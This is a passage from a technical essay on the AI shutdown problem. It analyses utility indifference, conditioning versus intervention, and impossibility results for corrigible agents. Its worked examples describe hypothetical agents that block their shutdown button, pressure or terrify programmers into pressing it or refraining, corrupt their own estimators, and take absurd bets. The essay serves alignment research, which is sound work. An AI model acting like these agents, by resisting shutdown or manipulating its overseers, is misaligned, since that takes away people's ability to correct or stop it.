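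That conclusion depends on what Everitt and colleagues count as harm. They measure performance by the original utility function, which they assume captures what the designers want. In the shutdown problem, that function may be wrong, and an agent with accurate foresight will protect a bad goal as well as a good one. Everitt and colleagues themselves list corrigibility among the problems of realistic agents.

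They also examine a "hedonistic" agent, which judges each step by the utility function it will have afterwards. Its best policy is to give itself a function that awards the maximum score to everything. The simple switch from U_N to U_S carries a similar risk when the shutdown reward is too large. None of the four rules creates this particular incentive, because none gives the agent credit for satisfying U_S.

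### Ignorance and indifference

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a later survey of research on artificial general intelligence, uses the word "ignorance" more broadly. It distinguishes ignorance from indifference as ways to counter an agent's drive to preserve itself. A designer makes an agent indifferent by modifying its reward so that it doesn't care which of certain future events occurs. An ignorant agent behaves as if some event, such as a shutdown or a change to its software, were certain not to happen.

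By this definition, the conditioning and intervention rules both make the agent ignorant, since under either rule it treats a press as impossible. But the review cites the 2016 paper for the idea, and the ignorant agent in that paper is closer to the carry-on agent, which expects a press but is wrong about what it will do next. Q-learning, the review's own example, is also closer to the carry-on rule, because a Q-learner values its actions as if it will always act optimally later.

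The difference has no effect in the 2016 paper because that paper assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend directly on whether it has modified itself. A modification then matters only through the agent's later actions, so assuming that it won't happen is equivalent to assuming that it won't change those actions. A bet on the button breaks this assumption, because the agent now loses 5 units from the press itself. The carry-on agent therefore refuses a bet that an agent certain the button won't be pressed would accept.

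Everitt and colleagues also write in their 2018 review that Armstrong showed that ignorance and indifference are equivalent "in a certain sense". The theorem is in his paper with O'Rourke and generalises their story of the two agents betting on a coin.

The theorem concerns events that the agent can't influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, after any history, it is equally likely under every policy. Let Z be such an event, let q be the probability that it doesn't happen, and let V be the reward that a policy can expect if it doesn't. Now compare two agents:

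- The ignorant agent acts as if Z were impossible, so it maximises V.
- The indifferent agent has accurate beliefs, but it receives a fixed reward c whenever Z happens and the normal reward otherwise. It maximises (1 − q) × c + q × V.

Neither agent can change q, and c is a constant, so the indifferent agent's total is V multiplied by a fixed positive number, plus another fixed number. Both agents therefore rank all policies in the same order.

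In the coin example, let Z be a press and let c be 0. If the only options are working and betting, the agent can't affect the chance of a press, so the theorem applies. The ignorant agent values working at 5 and betting at 6. The indifferent agent values working at 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and betting at 0.5 × 6 = 3, so both agents take the bet.

The theorem no longer holds once the agent can block the button or build the arm, because both change the chance of a press. Blocking raises q to 1, so it is worth 4 to the indifferent agent, which now prefers it to the bet. The ignorant agent still ranks blocking last and ranks building the arm first, with a value of 9. An agent that can affect the chance of a press needs the adjustable correction of utility indifference, which depends on a1, instead of the constant.

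Where the theorem does apply, it gives designers a useful choice of methods. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out "over 18" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 if it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of the guests, corrects any wrong wristband decision and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. Half the guests are adults, and the robot can judge a guest's age group correctly two times out of three. Its average reward is about 0.99 per guest if it gives everyone a wristband, but only 0.50 if it gives them just to guests who look old enough.

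The designers could make the robot act as if a human will check every guest. Or they could leave its beliefs unchanged and reward it only for the 1% of guests a human checks. In both cases, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. It can't influence which guests the human will check, so the two methods produce the same behaviour.

The theorem shows that a designer can give an agent accurate beliefs and change its reward to get the same behaviour that a false belief would produce. This weakens the worry that a capable agent will eventually discover that a belief built into it is false. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues point out that their ignorant agents could model self-modification accurately and still leave it out of the calculation they use to choose actions. But accurate beliefs won't correct the agent's bad decisions. An indifferent agent can know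 that a press is very likely and still sign the supplier's contract, because its reward after a press is the same whether or not anyone has to pay the penalty.

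## What happens if the agent acts as though the button will stay unpressed?

Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown reward that would adjust as the agent's prospects changed, so that the agent would never gain by making a button press more or less likely. Their construction achieves this, but it unintentionally makes the agent act as though it believes nobody will press the button. The agent will even pay for a machine that presses the button whenever things go badly.

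### A reward that adjusts

The 2015 version of utility indifference defines the modified agent's utility function in two cases:

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o shows no press

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if o shows a press

The correction f depends only on the first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1]

The first expectation is the average U_N over the cases without a press, and the second is the average U_S over the cases with one. Both assume that the agent will follow a1 with its best second action. U_S no longer has to be a fixed reward, so it can, for example, give a low score to a shutdown that leaves other machines running.

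The first term of f is a bonus that compensates the agent for the normal operation it loses when someone presses the button. The second is a penalty that cancels what the agent expects to get from shutting down. Suppose that after some first action the agent expects 10 units of U_N if the button isn't pressed and 3 units of U_S if it is. Then f is 10 − 3 = 7, and a press gives the agent a total of 3 + 7 = 10, the same as no press. Without the penalty, a press would give it 3 + 10 = 13, and the agent would want the button pressed. Without the bonus, a press would give it 3 − 3 = 0, and the agent would try to prevent it.

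If another first action raised the value of normal operation from 10 to 1,000, f would rise to 997 and the two cases would still have equal value. A fixed reward doesn't adjust in this way, which is why it failed for the agent that won the lottery.

The definition looks circular. To calculate f, the designer has to know which second action the agent will take, but the agent chooses that action by maximising U, which contains f. Soares and colleagues avoid the circle by working out the second action first:

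1. If there was no press, U is the same as U_N. The agent takes whichever a2 scores best by U_N, and f plays no part.
2. If there was a press, U is U_S plus f(a1). The agent has already taken a1, so f(a1) adds the same amount to every option, and the agent takes whichever a2 scores best by U_S.
3. The designer now knows the second action in every case and can calculate both expectations and subtract.

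Suppose the agent in the example could ignore a press and carry on working, for a U_S of 0. It would get 0 + 7 = 7 by carrying on and 3 + 7 = 10 by shutting down, so it shuts down. More generally, Theorem 3 of the paper states that after observing a press, the modified agent chooses a2 exactly as a maximiser of U_S would, which satisfies the first desideratum.

### Why the chance of a press drops out

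We write v(a1) for the bonus term E[U_N | not Press; a1]. The expected value of U for a first action then follows in three steps.

If there is no press, U equals U_N, so:

E[U | not Press; a1] = v(a1)

If there is a press, the penalty cancels the expected shutdown utility and leaves the bonus:

E[U | Press; a1] = E[U_S | Press; a1] + v(a1) − E[U_S | Press; a1] = v(a1)

The overall expectation weights these two values by their probabilities. The values are equal and the probabilities add up to 1, so:

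E[U; a1] = p(not Press; a1) × v(a1) + p(Press; a1) × v(a1) = v(a1)

The agent therefore ranks its first actions by v(a1) alone (Theorem 4). The proof requires some chance that the button stays unpressed, since otherwise v(a1) is undefined.

In the earlier example, normal operation was worth 10 to the agent, or 9 if it interfered with the button. The agent blocked the button when the shutdown reward was 0 and tried to get the button pressed when the reward was 20. Under utility indifference, leaving the button alone is worth 10, while blocking it or trying to get it pressed is worth 9, however much either changes the probability of a press. The agent would leave the button alone even if interfering reduced its utility by only 0.001 units.

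*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the result with another casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. Before the toss, the casino tops up the blue box to match the red one. The player knows the blue box may come up, but should still put all $100 in the red box, as if certain to get it, because the amount in the red box determines the payout either way. Similarly, the agent can know that a press is likely and still plan only for the case where the button stays unpressed.

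Because the agent acts as though the button will stay unpressed, it won't accept any loss of U_N to make a future shutdown safer or to keep its successor agents obedient, which is the subject of the paper's Theorem 6.

### Exactly like which base agent?

By Theorem 5, the modified agent chooses a1 "exactly like" a base agent that believes the button will not be pressed. If it then observes no press, it chooses a2 as a base agent would. This follows because Theorem 4 shows that both agents maximise v(a1) at the first step, and U equals U_N at the second step unless the button is pressed. The two agents could still choose differently if several options were equally good.

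This satisfies the last desideratum on the imitation reading if the designer specifies the base agent described by Theorem 5 as the one to copy. It doesn't satisfy the desideratum on the plain maximisation reading, which uses the agent's real beliefs. In the earlier example with the coin, the contract and the arm, the conditioning agent built the arm, which was worth 1.5 units by U_N, although blocking was worth 4.

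The base agent in Theorem 5 believes that the button will stay unpressed even after building a machine to press it, and it adjusts its other beliefs to fit. This differs from having no button, because an agent without one would see no use for an arm that presses it. The base agent is like a homeowner who is certain that the burglar alarm won't sound tonight, connects the alarm to the front door, and concludes that no burglar will come through it.

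### The coin and the arm

The paper's example uses the same coin, but building the arm carries no penalty, and the agent can only watch the coin or build the arm. Watching is worth 5, as it is under the conditioning rule. Building the arm is worth 10, because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent therefore builds the arm, and it would still do so with any penalty of less than 5 units.

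The agent can make this calculation while knowing that the coin is fair, because the arm changes its compensation for a press. If the agent only watches, the correction makes a press worth 5 on average. If the correction stayed the same, an arm that turned every tails into a press would replace a result of 0 with one of 5, and would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. But the correction depends on a1. Once the arm is in place, the average without a press is 10, so the correction makes the average after a press 10 as well. The agent therefore correctly expects 10 units of U whichever way the coin lands, even though the arm achieves nothing as measured by U_N.

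The agent acts as though committing to press the button after bad luck would prevent the bad luck. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". It violates the third desideratum, because the agent has an incentive to cause the button to be pressed.

Theorem 4 doesn't prevent this, because it rules out giving up U_N to change how often the button gets pressed only if doing so lowers v(a1). The arm raises v(a1) by changing *when* the button gets pressed.

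The same incentive can lead the agent to try to change the programmers' minds. Suppose they distrust the agent's idea of good news and would press the button 80% of the time after heads, but only 20% of the time after tails. If the button isn't pressed, the probability of heads is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, so the agent values its prospects at 2. If it could persuade them to press 20% of the time after heads and 80% of the time after tails, it would value its prospects at 8. It would therefore give up nearly 6 units to persuade them, even though the overall chance of a press would stay at 50%. Soares and colleagues warn, without numbers, that an agent that expects people to shut it down after what it considers very good news has an incentive to modify those people. This incentive violates the second desideratum.

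An agent that can't reach its button may have to provoke someone into pressing it. It could commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever it gets a disappointing result. In a later version of the story, from the discussion around *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, the agent terrifies its user after every setback, because it doesn't count a setback against its plans if that setback always leads to a press.

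### Winning the lottery by losing it

Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, uses a lottery to show how far the agent will go. Let U_N be the amount of money the agent makes. The agent can buy a ticket and build an arm that presses the button unless the ticket wins.

Suppose the ticket costs $2 and has a one in 10 million chance of winning $5 million. It returns 50 cents on average, for a loss of $1.50, so the agent wouldn't buy it without the arm. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so an agent that assumes it will stay unpressed values the plan at $4,999,998. It would still go ahead if the arm cost a million dollars. In reality, the agent almost certainly loses the money and gets shut down.

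The agent would value the plan just as highly if the chance of winning were one in a trillion. This fault is worse than ordinary overconfidence, because the agent can plan as though the least likely outcome it can think of were certain, as long as it has a reliable way to get the button pressed in every other case.

*A Pedagogical Guide* illustrates the problem with a coin story that differs from the paper's case. A casino calculates that a covered coin makes the blue box worth $50 on average, so it puts $50 in the red box and then uncovers the coin. If the coin shows tails, the blue box is empty and the player presses a button to get the red one. The compensation is then out of date, and the casino could fix that by changing the amount in the red box after uncovering the coin. In the paper's case, the agent commits to the arm before the coin lands, and the correction already accounts for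 the arm.

Arbital's entry on utility indifference describes the same fault in a rule that does give weight to the pressed case. Under this rule, the agent maximises 0.75 × E[U_N | not Press; a1] + 0.25 × E[U_S | Press; a1], with the weights fixed in advance. In the example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every case without a press, and those cases carry three quarters of the weight, so the agent behaves as though it had cut the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%.

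Setting the weights to the real probabilities of a press may not repair this, because those probabilities depend on the agent's plan. There may be no plan that produces the same probabilities the agent used to choose it. Arbital's example starts with a 10% chance of a press. At that weight, a plan to press the button if the asteroid hits seems to cut the chance of an impact to 10%. But this plan makes a press 99% likely, and at that weight, pressing if the asteroid misses seems better. That second plan makes a press only 1% likely, so the first looks better again.

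### Is this evidential decision theory?

The phrase "managing the news" comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory. An evidential agent values an action by how good the world probably is if it takes that action, whereas a causal agent counts only what the action causes. The two can disagree when an action is a symptom of something it doesn't cause. In a standard example, a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be bad news about its genes, although refusing doesn't change them.

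Philosophers still disagree about which cases show that this is irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept Lewis's charge but not his main example, Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second box, which holds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. They point out that some rival theories give the same advice without sharing evidential decision theory's ostrich-like attitude to bad news, and they offer a new case to isolate the fault.

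An agent with this fault can be expensive to own. In a comment on Fallenstein's (2014) post *Exploiting EDT*, Daniel Dewey observed that an evidential agent wants to manage the news and can be made to pay a lot to do so. Someone selling arms to the agent in the coin example could charge it almost 5 units for each one.

Soares and colleagues say only that their agent's behaviour is reminiscent of evidential decision theory, and the likeness is limited. An evidential agent that maximised U_N with accurate beliefs wouldn't spend resources on building the arm. The coin would still have an even chance of landing tails if the agent built it, so building it would not be evidence of a better outcome. The modified agent differs because it conditions on the button staying unpressed as well as on its own action, even when a press is very likely.

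A causal agent given the same U would build the arm too. Building it causes the agent to get 10 units of U on average however the coin lands, because f adjusts U to give that result. Replacing the agent's decision theory while keeping the 2015 utility function would therefore leave the fault in place. The fault comes from the conditional expectation inside the correction, so a designer would have to put any counterfactual reasoning there.

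### Tegmark's question

The 2015 paper shows that one way of combining U_N and U_S has these consequences. The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether *every* utility function that makes an agent maximise U_N until the button is pressed and U_S afterwards has the same faults, including functions that combine the two in more complicated ways.

In *Generalizing the Corrigibility paper's impossibility result?*, Fallenstein replies that the answer is either trivial or depends on what the question means. Fallenstein describes the agent by its policy instead of its utility function. In the three-step model, a policy is a first action and a rule that gives a second action for each observation.

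There is little dispute that the second action should maximise U_S after a press and U_N otherwise. For the first action, the 2015 paper in effect chooses the a1 that maximises E[U_N | not Press; a1]. If "maximise U_N until a press" means this, the demand determines the agent's behaviour in every possible situation, except where actions tie.

Other utility functions can meet the same demand, but they all produce the same behaviour. For instance, a designer could halve U_S and recalculate the correction to match. The new function would assign different numbers to many outcomes, but the agent would still take the same first action and respond to each observation in the same way. Every function that meets the demand makes the agent build the arm, because the demand includes building it. Tegmark's conjecture is then true, but it adds nothing to what the 2015 theorems established about utility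 functions.

If the demand means something else, Tegmark's question can't be answered until someone says what it means. Fallenstein mentions Armstrong's original version of indifference, which avoids the lottery problem but has other bad consequences. Whether that version still counts as maximising U_N before a press depends on what designers want, so a theorem can't settle it.

The first half of this argument seems right. Each of the four rules for a1 compared earlier also fixes a whole policy, so each would give its own trivial answer. For example, the foresight rule, whatever utility function produces it, always blocks when the penalty for blocking is small enough. But the second half leaves out the possibility that a designer could state a few precise conditions that rule out some policies without choosing a single one, and then ask whether any agent can meet them all.

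### Conditions weaker than a policy

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* takes this approach with two conditions:

- Sane pure bets: if two actions lead to the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U_N.
- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected U_N than another given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it, whatever the two actions do to the chance of a press.

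The first condition is one way to make the last desideratum precise. The second expresses the bans on preventing and causing a press, because an agent that violates it gives up utility in both cases to get the odds of a press that it wants. Both conditions sound reasonable, and neither covers all of the agent's choices.

The proof uses a story about a war between two countries, in which a courier carries the agent's bet to one side and persuades its king to surrender. One commenter suggests reading the war as a shutdown. With the same numbers, suppose the agent can either alarm the programmers, which makes a button press 90% likely, or reassure them, which makes it 10% likely. The agent also bets on whether they will press the button, and pays a fee of 0.1 if it bets on the result it has made more likely.

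| Action | U_N if no press | U_N if a press | Chance of a press | Expected U_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, bet on no press | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alarm, bet on a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reassure, bet on a press | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reassure, bet on no press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Under the first condition, an agent that alarms the programmers should bet on a press, since 0.8 is more than 0.1. Weak indifference then favours reassuring them and betting on a press, because that saves the fee in both cases. But once the agent has reassured them, it should bet on no press, again for 0.8 instead of 0.1. Weak indifference then favours alarming them and betting on no press, which again saves the fee but returns the agent to where it started. Its preferences form a circle, so no agent with consistent preferences can satisfy both conditions. The post shows that a similar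 case exists for any utility function that doesn't treat all outcomes alike.

This is close to the kind of theorem Tegmark wanted. It covers every way of combining U_N and U_S, and it doesn't assume the policy in advance. The 2015 agent always satisfies weak indifference, because an action that is better both with and without a press is better without one. The agent must therefore break the other condition, as it does in the table, where it ranks the actions by the "no press" column and chooses the first, which has an expected U_N of only 0.1.

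The post gives a more extreme example of a bad bet than the supplier's contract. The 2015 agent will accept a bet that gains it one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses it a million if somebody does, no matter how likely a press is.

The theorem doesn't show which condition to give up. One commenter rejects sane pure bets with the example of an AI that uses medicine to make people more intelligent. It could run careful studies with the participants' cooperation, or it could release a virus that makes people more intelligent but also makes them love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a press is close to zero either way, and the virus scores higher by U_N because it works sooner. If the chances are equal, the condition requires the AI to release the virus. This is a good objection because two actions can lead to the same chance of a press for very different reasons.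 So Fallenstein's point about acceptable formalisations still applies, but designers can now argue about one condition at a time.

The theorem is also about bad bets and doesn't show that an agent must manage the news. A condition aimed at the arm, which isn't from the literature, gives a different result. Suppose two first actions leave the chances of everything except a press the same, and one of them scores higher by U_N for every possible observation. The condition requires the agent to prefer that one, so it must never give up U_N merely to change when, or how often, the button gets pressed.

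This condition forbids the arm if it costs 1 unit, because the coin remains fair and the agent has 1 unit less for every combination of coin and button. It forbids blocking the button at a cost for the same reason. It allows paying to weight the coin towards heads, because that changes the chances of something other than a press. It neither requires nor forbids a bet that gains 1 unit without a press and loses 5 with one, since neither accepting nor refusing is better in every case. The condition therefore leaves part of the agent's policy open, as it should, because it is meant to be more precise than an informal wish but less complete than a full policy.

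The 2015 agent fails this test, but the intervention agent passes it in the coin example. The intervention agent values each action with the button held unpressed and the coin's odds unchanged, so an action that scores lower for every observation also gets a lower value. Its preferences are consistent because it ranks actions by a single number. A designer who asks only for this condition can therefore avoid managing the news. However, the designer must specify which facts are part of the button and which belong to the rest of the world, and that may be difficult once the programmers' opinions affect both.

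*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* asks for an agent that turns down every opportunity to spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed. It argues that such an agent's choices would reveal incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options the agent neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. An expected-utility maximiser can't have such preferences, because it assigns every option a number. Thornley's result about short and long working lives also assumes complete preferences. On this approach, a designer may have to give up one of the 2015 paper's assumptions about rational choice instead of looking for a better correction to add to U_S.

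## Does reasoning by intervention instead of conditioning remove the fault?

The 2015 agent has an incentive to have the arm because its correction averages over the cases without a press, and the arm determines which cases those are. An agent that reasons by intervention keeps every case and evaluates them all as if the button were not pressed. This removes the incentive to influence which cases are averaged, known as managing the news. The agent still takes bad bets and neglects to prepare for a shutdown, and such bets are hard to avoid for any agent indifferent to its button.

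### Holding the button still

To intervene on the button, the agent needs a causal model, meaning a description of what determines what. In the coin example, the programmers and the arm determine whether the button goes down, and the coin determines what the arm does. The agent calculates E[U_N; do(not Press), a1] in three steps:

1. It deletes whatever normally determines the button's state and sets the button to unpressed.
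2. It leaves the probabilities of everything that comes before the button as they were.
3. It works out what would follow, including its own second action, and averages U_N over the results.

Suppose that building the arm does not itself reduce utility and that nothing else ever presses the button. Conditioning discards the cases in which the coin lands tails, but intervening keeps them and treats the button as staying up anyway. The expected utility of building the arm is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as that of watching the coin. If building the arm does reduce utility, it is worse than watching.

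The lottery ticket also loses its appeal, because it returns 50 cents on average with or without an arm. If the programmers tend to press the button after heads, the agent gains nothing by persuading them to press it after tails instead, because its expected utility is 5 either way.

A designer could make the agent maximise this quantity directly. Keeping the 2015 construction and replacing only the average inside the correction does not work. The table below, which is not from the literature, compares three ways of compensating the agent for a press.

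| Compensated value of a press | Watch the coin | Build the free arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average U_N over the cases without a press | 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 |
| Average U_N with the button held unpressed | 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 |
| The U_N that this same case would have given without a press | 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |

In the middle row, the average is correct but the agent receives it only after tails, so the arm turns a result of 0 into a result of 5. The compensation removes the incentive only if it depends on what has already happened by the time of the press, as it did in Armstrong's original proposal.

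### Comparing worlds with the same history

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which shares its title with Arbital's entry, starts with a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. An ordinary agent would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted an agent that valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, so that it wouldn't bother. The designers can't simply look up the value of defecting and copy it, because the utility function may be too complicated for them to follow. (If they could look it up, they would lower it.)

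Armstrong's method connects the explosives to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. X almost always comes out as 1, which sets off the explosives, and very rarely as 0, which doesn't. The method then sorts possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group E, let U(E1) be the average utility if X = 1 and U(E0) the average if X = 0. If u is the agent's original utility function, the new one is:

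v(world) = u(world) if X = 0, or if X never takes place

v(world) = u(world) − U(E1) + U(E0) if X = 1

Averaging the second line over the worlds with X = 1 gives U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0), so the agent expects the same utility from both results. Because this holds for each history separately, the probability of the explosion doesn't affect the agent's decisions before X.

Armstrong's formula looks almost the same as the correction in *Corrigibility*, but it makes the agent indifferent to a random event after the press rather than to the press itself. It also compensates the agent using only worlds with the same past, whereas *Corrigibility* uses an average over all the cases without a press. Suppose the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button. Armstrong's formula compares this world with one in which the coin landed tails and the arm pressed the button, but the measurement came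 out the other way. The coin yields no utility in either world, so the arm gains nothing by pressing the button.

The 2010 proposal also has no U_S. An agent that somehow survived the explosion would want the same things as before.

Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss because its probability stays fixed whatever the agent learns. If the agent could work out in advance that X = 0 was impossible, the correction would involve dividing zero by zero. Applying the correction a second time changes nothing, so an agent that can rewrite itself and already has the correction seems to have no reason to drop it. But Armstrong warned in the 2010 paper against relying on this, because someone might threaten to destroy agents that have the correction, or the agent might raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never takes place.

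### A signal that might not arrive

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the method from destroying an agent to changing its goal. Armstrong preferred to alter what the agent values, and rejected the simpler plan of making it believe that nobody will ever press the button. "The button will never be pressed" is hard to define in basic terms, and giving a potential superintelligence false beliefs could have unpredictable results.

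In his set-up, pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event either lets it through or blocks it. The designers only have to define this event, and they can make blocking so unlikely that shutdown works in practice. The agent values each world in which the signal gets through as much as the same world with the signal blocked, so it plans as if the signal will be blocked. If the designers instead gave each world with a blocked signal the value of the same world with the signal let through, the agent would plan as if the shutdown always worked.

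To change the agent's goal from u to v, Armstrong replaces its utility function with:

v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + C

Here u → v means that the signal gets through, u → u means that the random event blocks it, and C collects constants from earlier changes. Armstrong proves that the agent acts as a "pure u maximiser" before the change and a pure v maximiser after it, and gains nothing by preventing or causing the change. With U_N for u and U_S for v, this is very close to the construction in *Corrigibility*. The main difference is that the bonus is the U_N the agent could expect after a failed signal instead of the U_N it could expect without a press.

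The notation makes that difference easy to miss. *Corrigibility* assumes that pressing the button always works, so "the agent keeps its old goal" and "nobody pressed the button" mean the same thing. A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference*, a later post about Armstrong's formula, read u → u this way and found the old fault again. In the example, an agent that wants paperclips builds a sub-agent and then goes to sleep. The sub-agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, each amount equally likely, and can make one paperclip from each unit. It can also press a button that changes the first agent's goal to staples, and then make 42 staples.

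If the sub-agent never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average. If the first agent instead designs the sub-agent to press the button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer, the cases without a press average 8 paperclips. If the bonus is 8, the first agent values the whole plan at 8 and chooses it, just as the 2015 agent chooses the arm.

The post's author replied that u → u covers only the cases in which someone presses the button and the change then fails. In those cases, the sub-agent has between 1 and 5 units of material and makes 3 paperclips on average. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, and the first agent has no reason to prefer it.

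The commenter then worked out what such an agent maximises if it makes one choice and goes to sleep. The value of its plan is:

p(not Press) × E[U_N | not Press] + p(Press) × E[U_N | Press, blocked]

The random event is independent of everything else and has no effect if nobody presses the button. Adding "blocked" to the condition of the first expectation therefore doesn't change it, and the whole sum becomes E[U_N | blocked]. The event has no causes in the model for the agent to learn about, so intervening gives the same answer as conditioning, and E[U_N; do(blocked)] = E[U_N | blocked].

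This lets designers get the effect of an intervention without writing a causal model or deciding which of the programmers' opinions count as part of the button. They only need a source of randomness that the agent can't affect and that doesn't depend on anything else the agent cares about.

The agent must not be able to influence whether the signal is blocked. If it could, it could arrange for someone to press the button in every case and then jam the wire only if the coin landed heads. A blocked signal would then guarantee heads, and the agent would be managing the news again. This independence is harder to secure because the random event is rare. Suppose the event blocks one signal in a billion, while sabotage stops one in a million. If the designers define "blocked" as "the signal didn't arrive", sabotage is about a thousand times more likely to be the explanation, and the agent may be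 able to influence sabotage. They have to define "blocked" as a particular result of the random event instead.

### A jammed button and a dead one

Intervening on the press corresponds to a base agent that believes something will hold the button up. Intervening on the signal corresponds to one that believes people may well press the button, but that pressing it won't do anything. The two can lead to opposite choices, though the commenter who derived the formula described them as slightly different.

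An agent that imagines that the button is jammed signs the supplier's contract from the earlier example. An agent that imagines that the wire is dead still expects people to press the button at the usual rate, so it refuses to sign, as the carry-on agent did. It would sign if the penalty depended on the shutdown itself. The discussion under *Double indifference is better indifference* acknowledges that the agent will accept bets at any odds against ever changing its goal.

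An agent that plans as if the button's wire were dead also has to consider what people do when they press the button and nothing happens. Suppose the programmers would respond by cutting the power before the coin pays out. If the chance of a press is 0.5 and the coin is worth 5 on average, the agent expects only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 from working. Giving up 1 unit to prevent a press leaves 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent prevents it, even though the false belief was supposed to remove this incentive.

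A jammed button can cause the same trouble, because programmers who find it stuck may also unplug the agent. The agent then has a reason to talk them out of wanting to press it. Armstrong specifies that a blocked signal stays blocked, with no further change of goal allowed, but programmers could still cut the power. A footnote in the paper concedes that a failed change may not be equivalent to having an unchanging goal, especially when other agents are involved. The objection doesn't apply if people have no other way to stop the agent, but few designers would want to rely on a single button.

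### No preparation for the change

Even when other people don't react, the agent plans for a future that almost certainly won't happen. One of Armstrong's lemmas describes an agent that can raise U_N by some amount now or by a different amount later, and knows that its goal will change in between. The lemma shows that the agent picks the larger amount, as if the change weren't coming. If it could gain 3 units now or 4 later, it would wait and end up with neither.

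Armstrong offers the agent's waiting as evidence that it doesn't plan strategically around the change. If corrigibility means imitating a base agent, waiting is a success, because a base agent that expected to keep its goal would wait too. But an agent meant to maximise the base agent's utility with accurate beliefs has given up 3 units it could have had.

Armstrong accepts two other drawbacks. The agent has no incentive to press the button, disable it or preserve it, and may take it apart if it needs the materials. It will also sacrifice anything it might value after the change for a tiny gain under its present goal. Armstrong calls this a feature of the set-up, since indifference requires it, but admits that it may be undesirable. For example, the agent might leave heavy machinery in a dangerous position to save one second of normal work, even though U_S will soon reward it for making the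 site safe.

Armstrong's agent can also gain by corrupting its own estimates, because its compensation depends on how much utility it expects. Suppose its true expected utility is 10 units and it changes its estimator to report 14. If someone then presses the button, the compensation is 4 units too high. The agent is no longer indifferent to a press, because a press now gives it more utility than continuing would.

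*Double indifference is better indifference* points out that the agent wouldn't ruin its estimator completely, because it needs the estimator for later decisions, but it might still distort it slightly. The post adds a second layer of compensation to prevent this. When the agent changes its estimator, it loses the compensation it would expect under the new one and gains the compensation its current estimator predicts. The agent then gains nothing by tampering, but can still benefit from a more accurate estimator. The second layer isn't needed if each estimator predicts that the next will agree with it on average, as an ideal reasoner would. Real systems only approximate this, so designers who use Armstrong's formula would probably need some such protection.

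### Can an indifferent agent refuse bad bets?

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives a reason to doubt that a better correction would stop the agent from taking absurd bets. No agent with consistent preferences can always satisfy both sane pure bets and weak indifference. Sane pure bets requires that, if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U_N. Weak indifference requires that the agent prefers one action to another if it does better both with and without a press.

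Replacing the ordinary conditional expectations in both conditions with interventions doesn't remove the fault in the earlier example, where the agent alarmed or reassured its programmers and bet on what they would do. Each bet's payoff depends only on the button's state, so holding the button in one position gives the same payoff as learning that it is in that position. All the numbers stay the same, so the two conditions still lead the agent in a circle, and the intervention agent makes the same poor choice as the 2015 agent.

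Replacing weak indifference with a more intuitive condition doesn't help either. Suppose we only ask that the agent be indifferent between two actions when they are equally good given a press and equally good given no press. The post derives weak indifference from this and sane pure bets:

1. Let action A do better than action B both with and without a press.
2. Imagine a third action, C, with A's payoffs and B's chance of a press.
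3. C and B make a press equally likely and C has the higher expected U_N, so the agent prefers C to B.
4. A and C have the same payoffs in each case, so the agent is indifferent between them.
5. If its preferences are consistent, it therefore prefers A to B.

This result is strong because the starting condition requires little more than indifference to the probability of a button press. The result also assumes that preferences are complete enough to carry over from C to A, and that an action like C could exist.

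Interventions improve the conditions in another way, because weak indifference as written can *require* an agent to manage the news. Consider an example that is not from the literature. An investment will return 0, 4 or 10 units with equal probability, and it pays out even if the agent is off. The programmers will press the button only if the return is 0, but the agent can pay 1 unit to make them also press it after a return of 4.

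| Action | Average U_N given a press | Average U_N given no press | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the programmers alone | 0 | (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 | 4.67 |
| Pay to change when they press | (0 + 4) / 2 − 1 = 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 3.67 |

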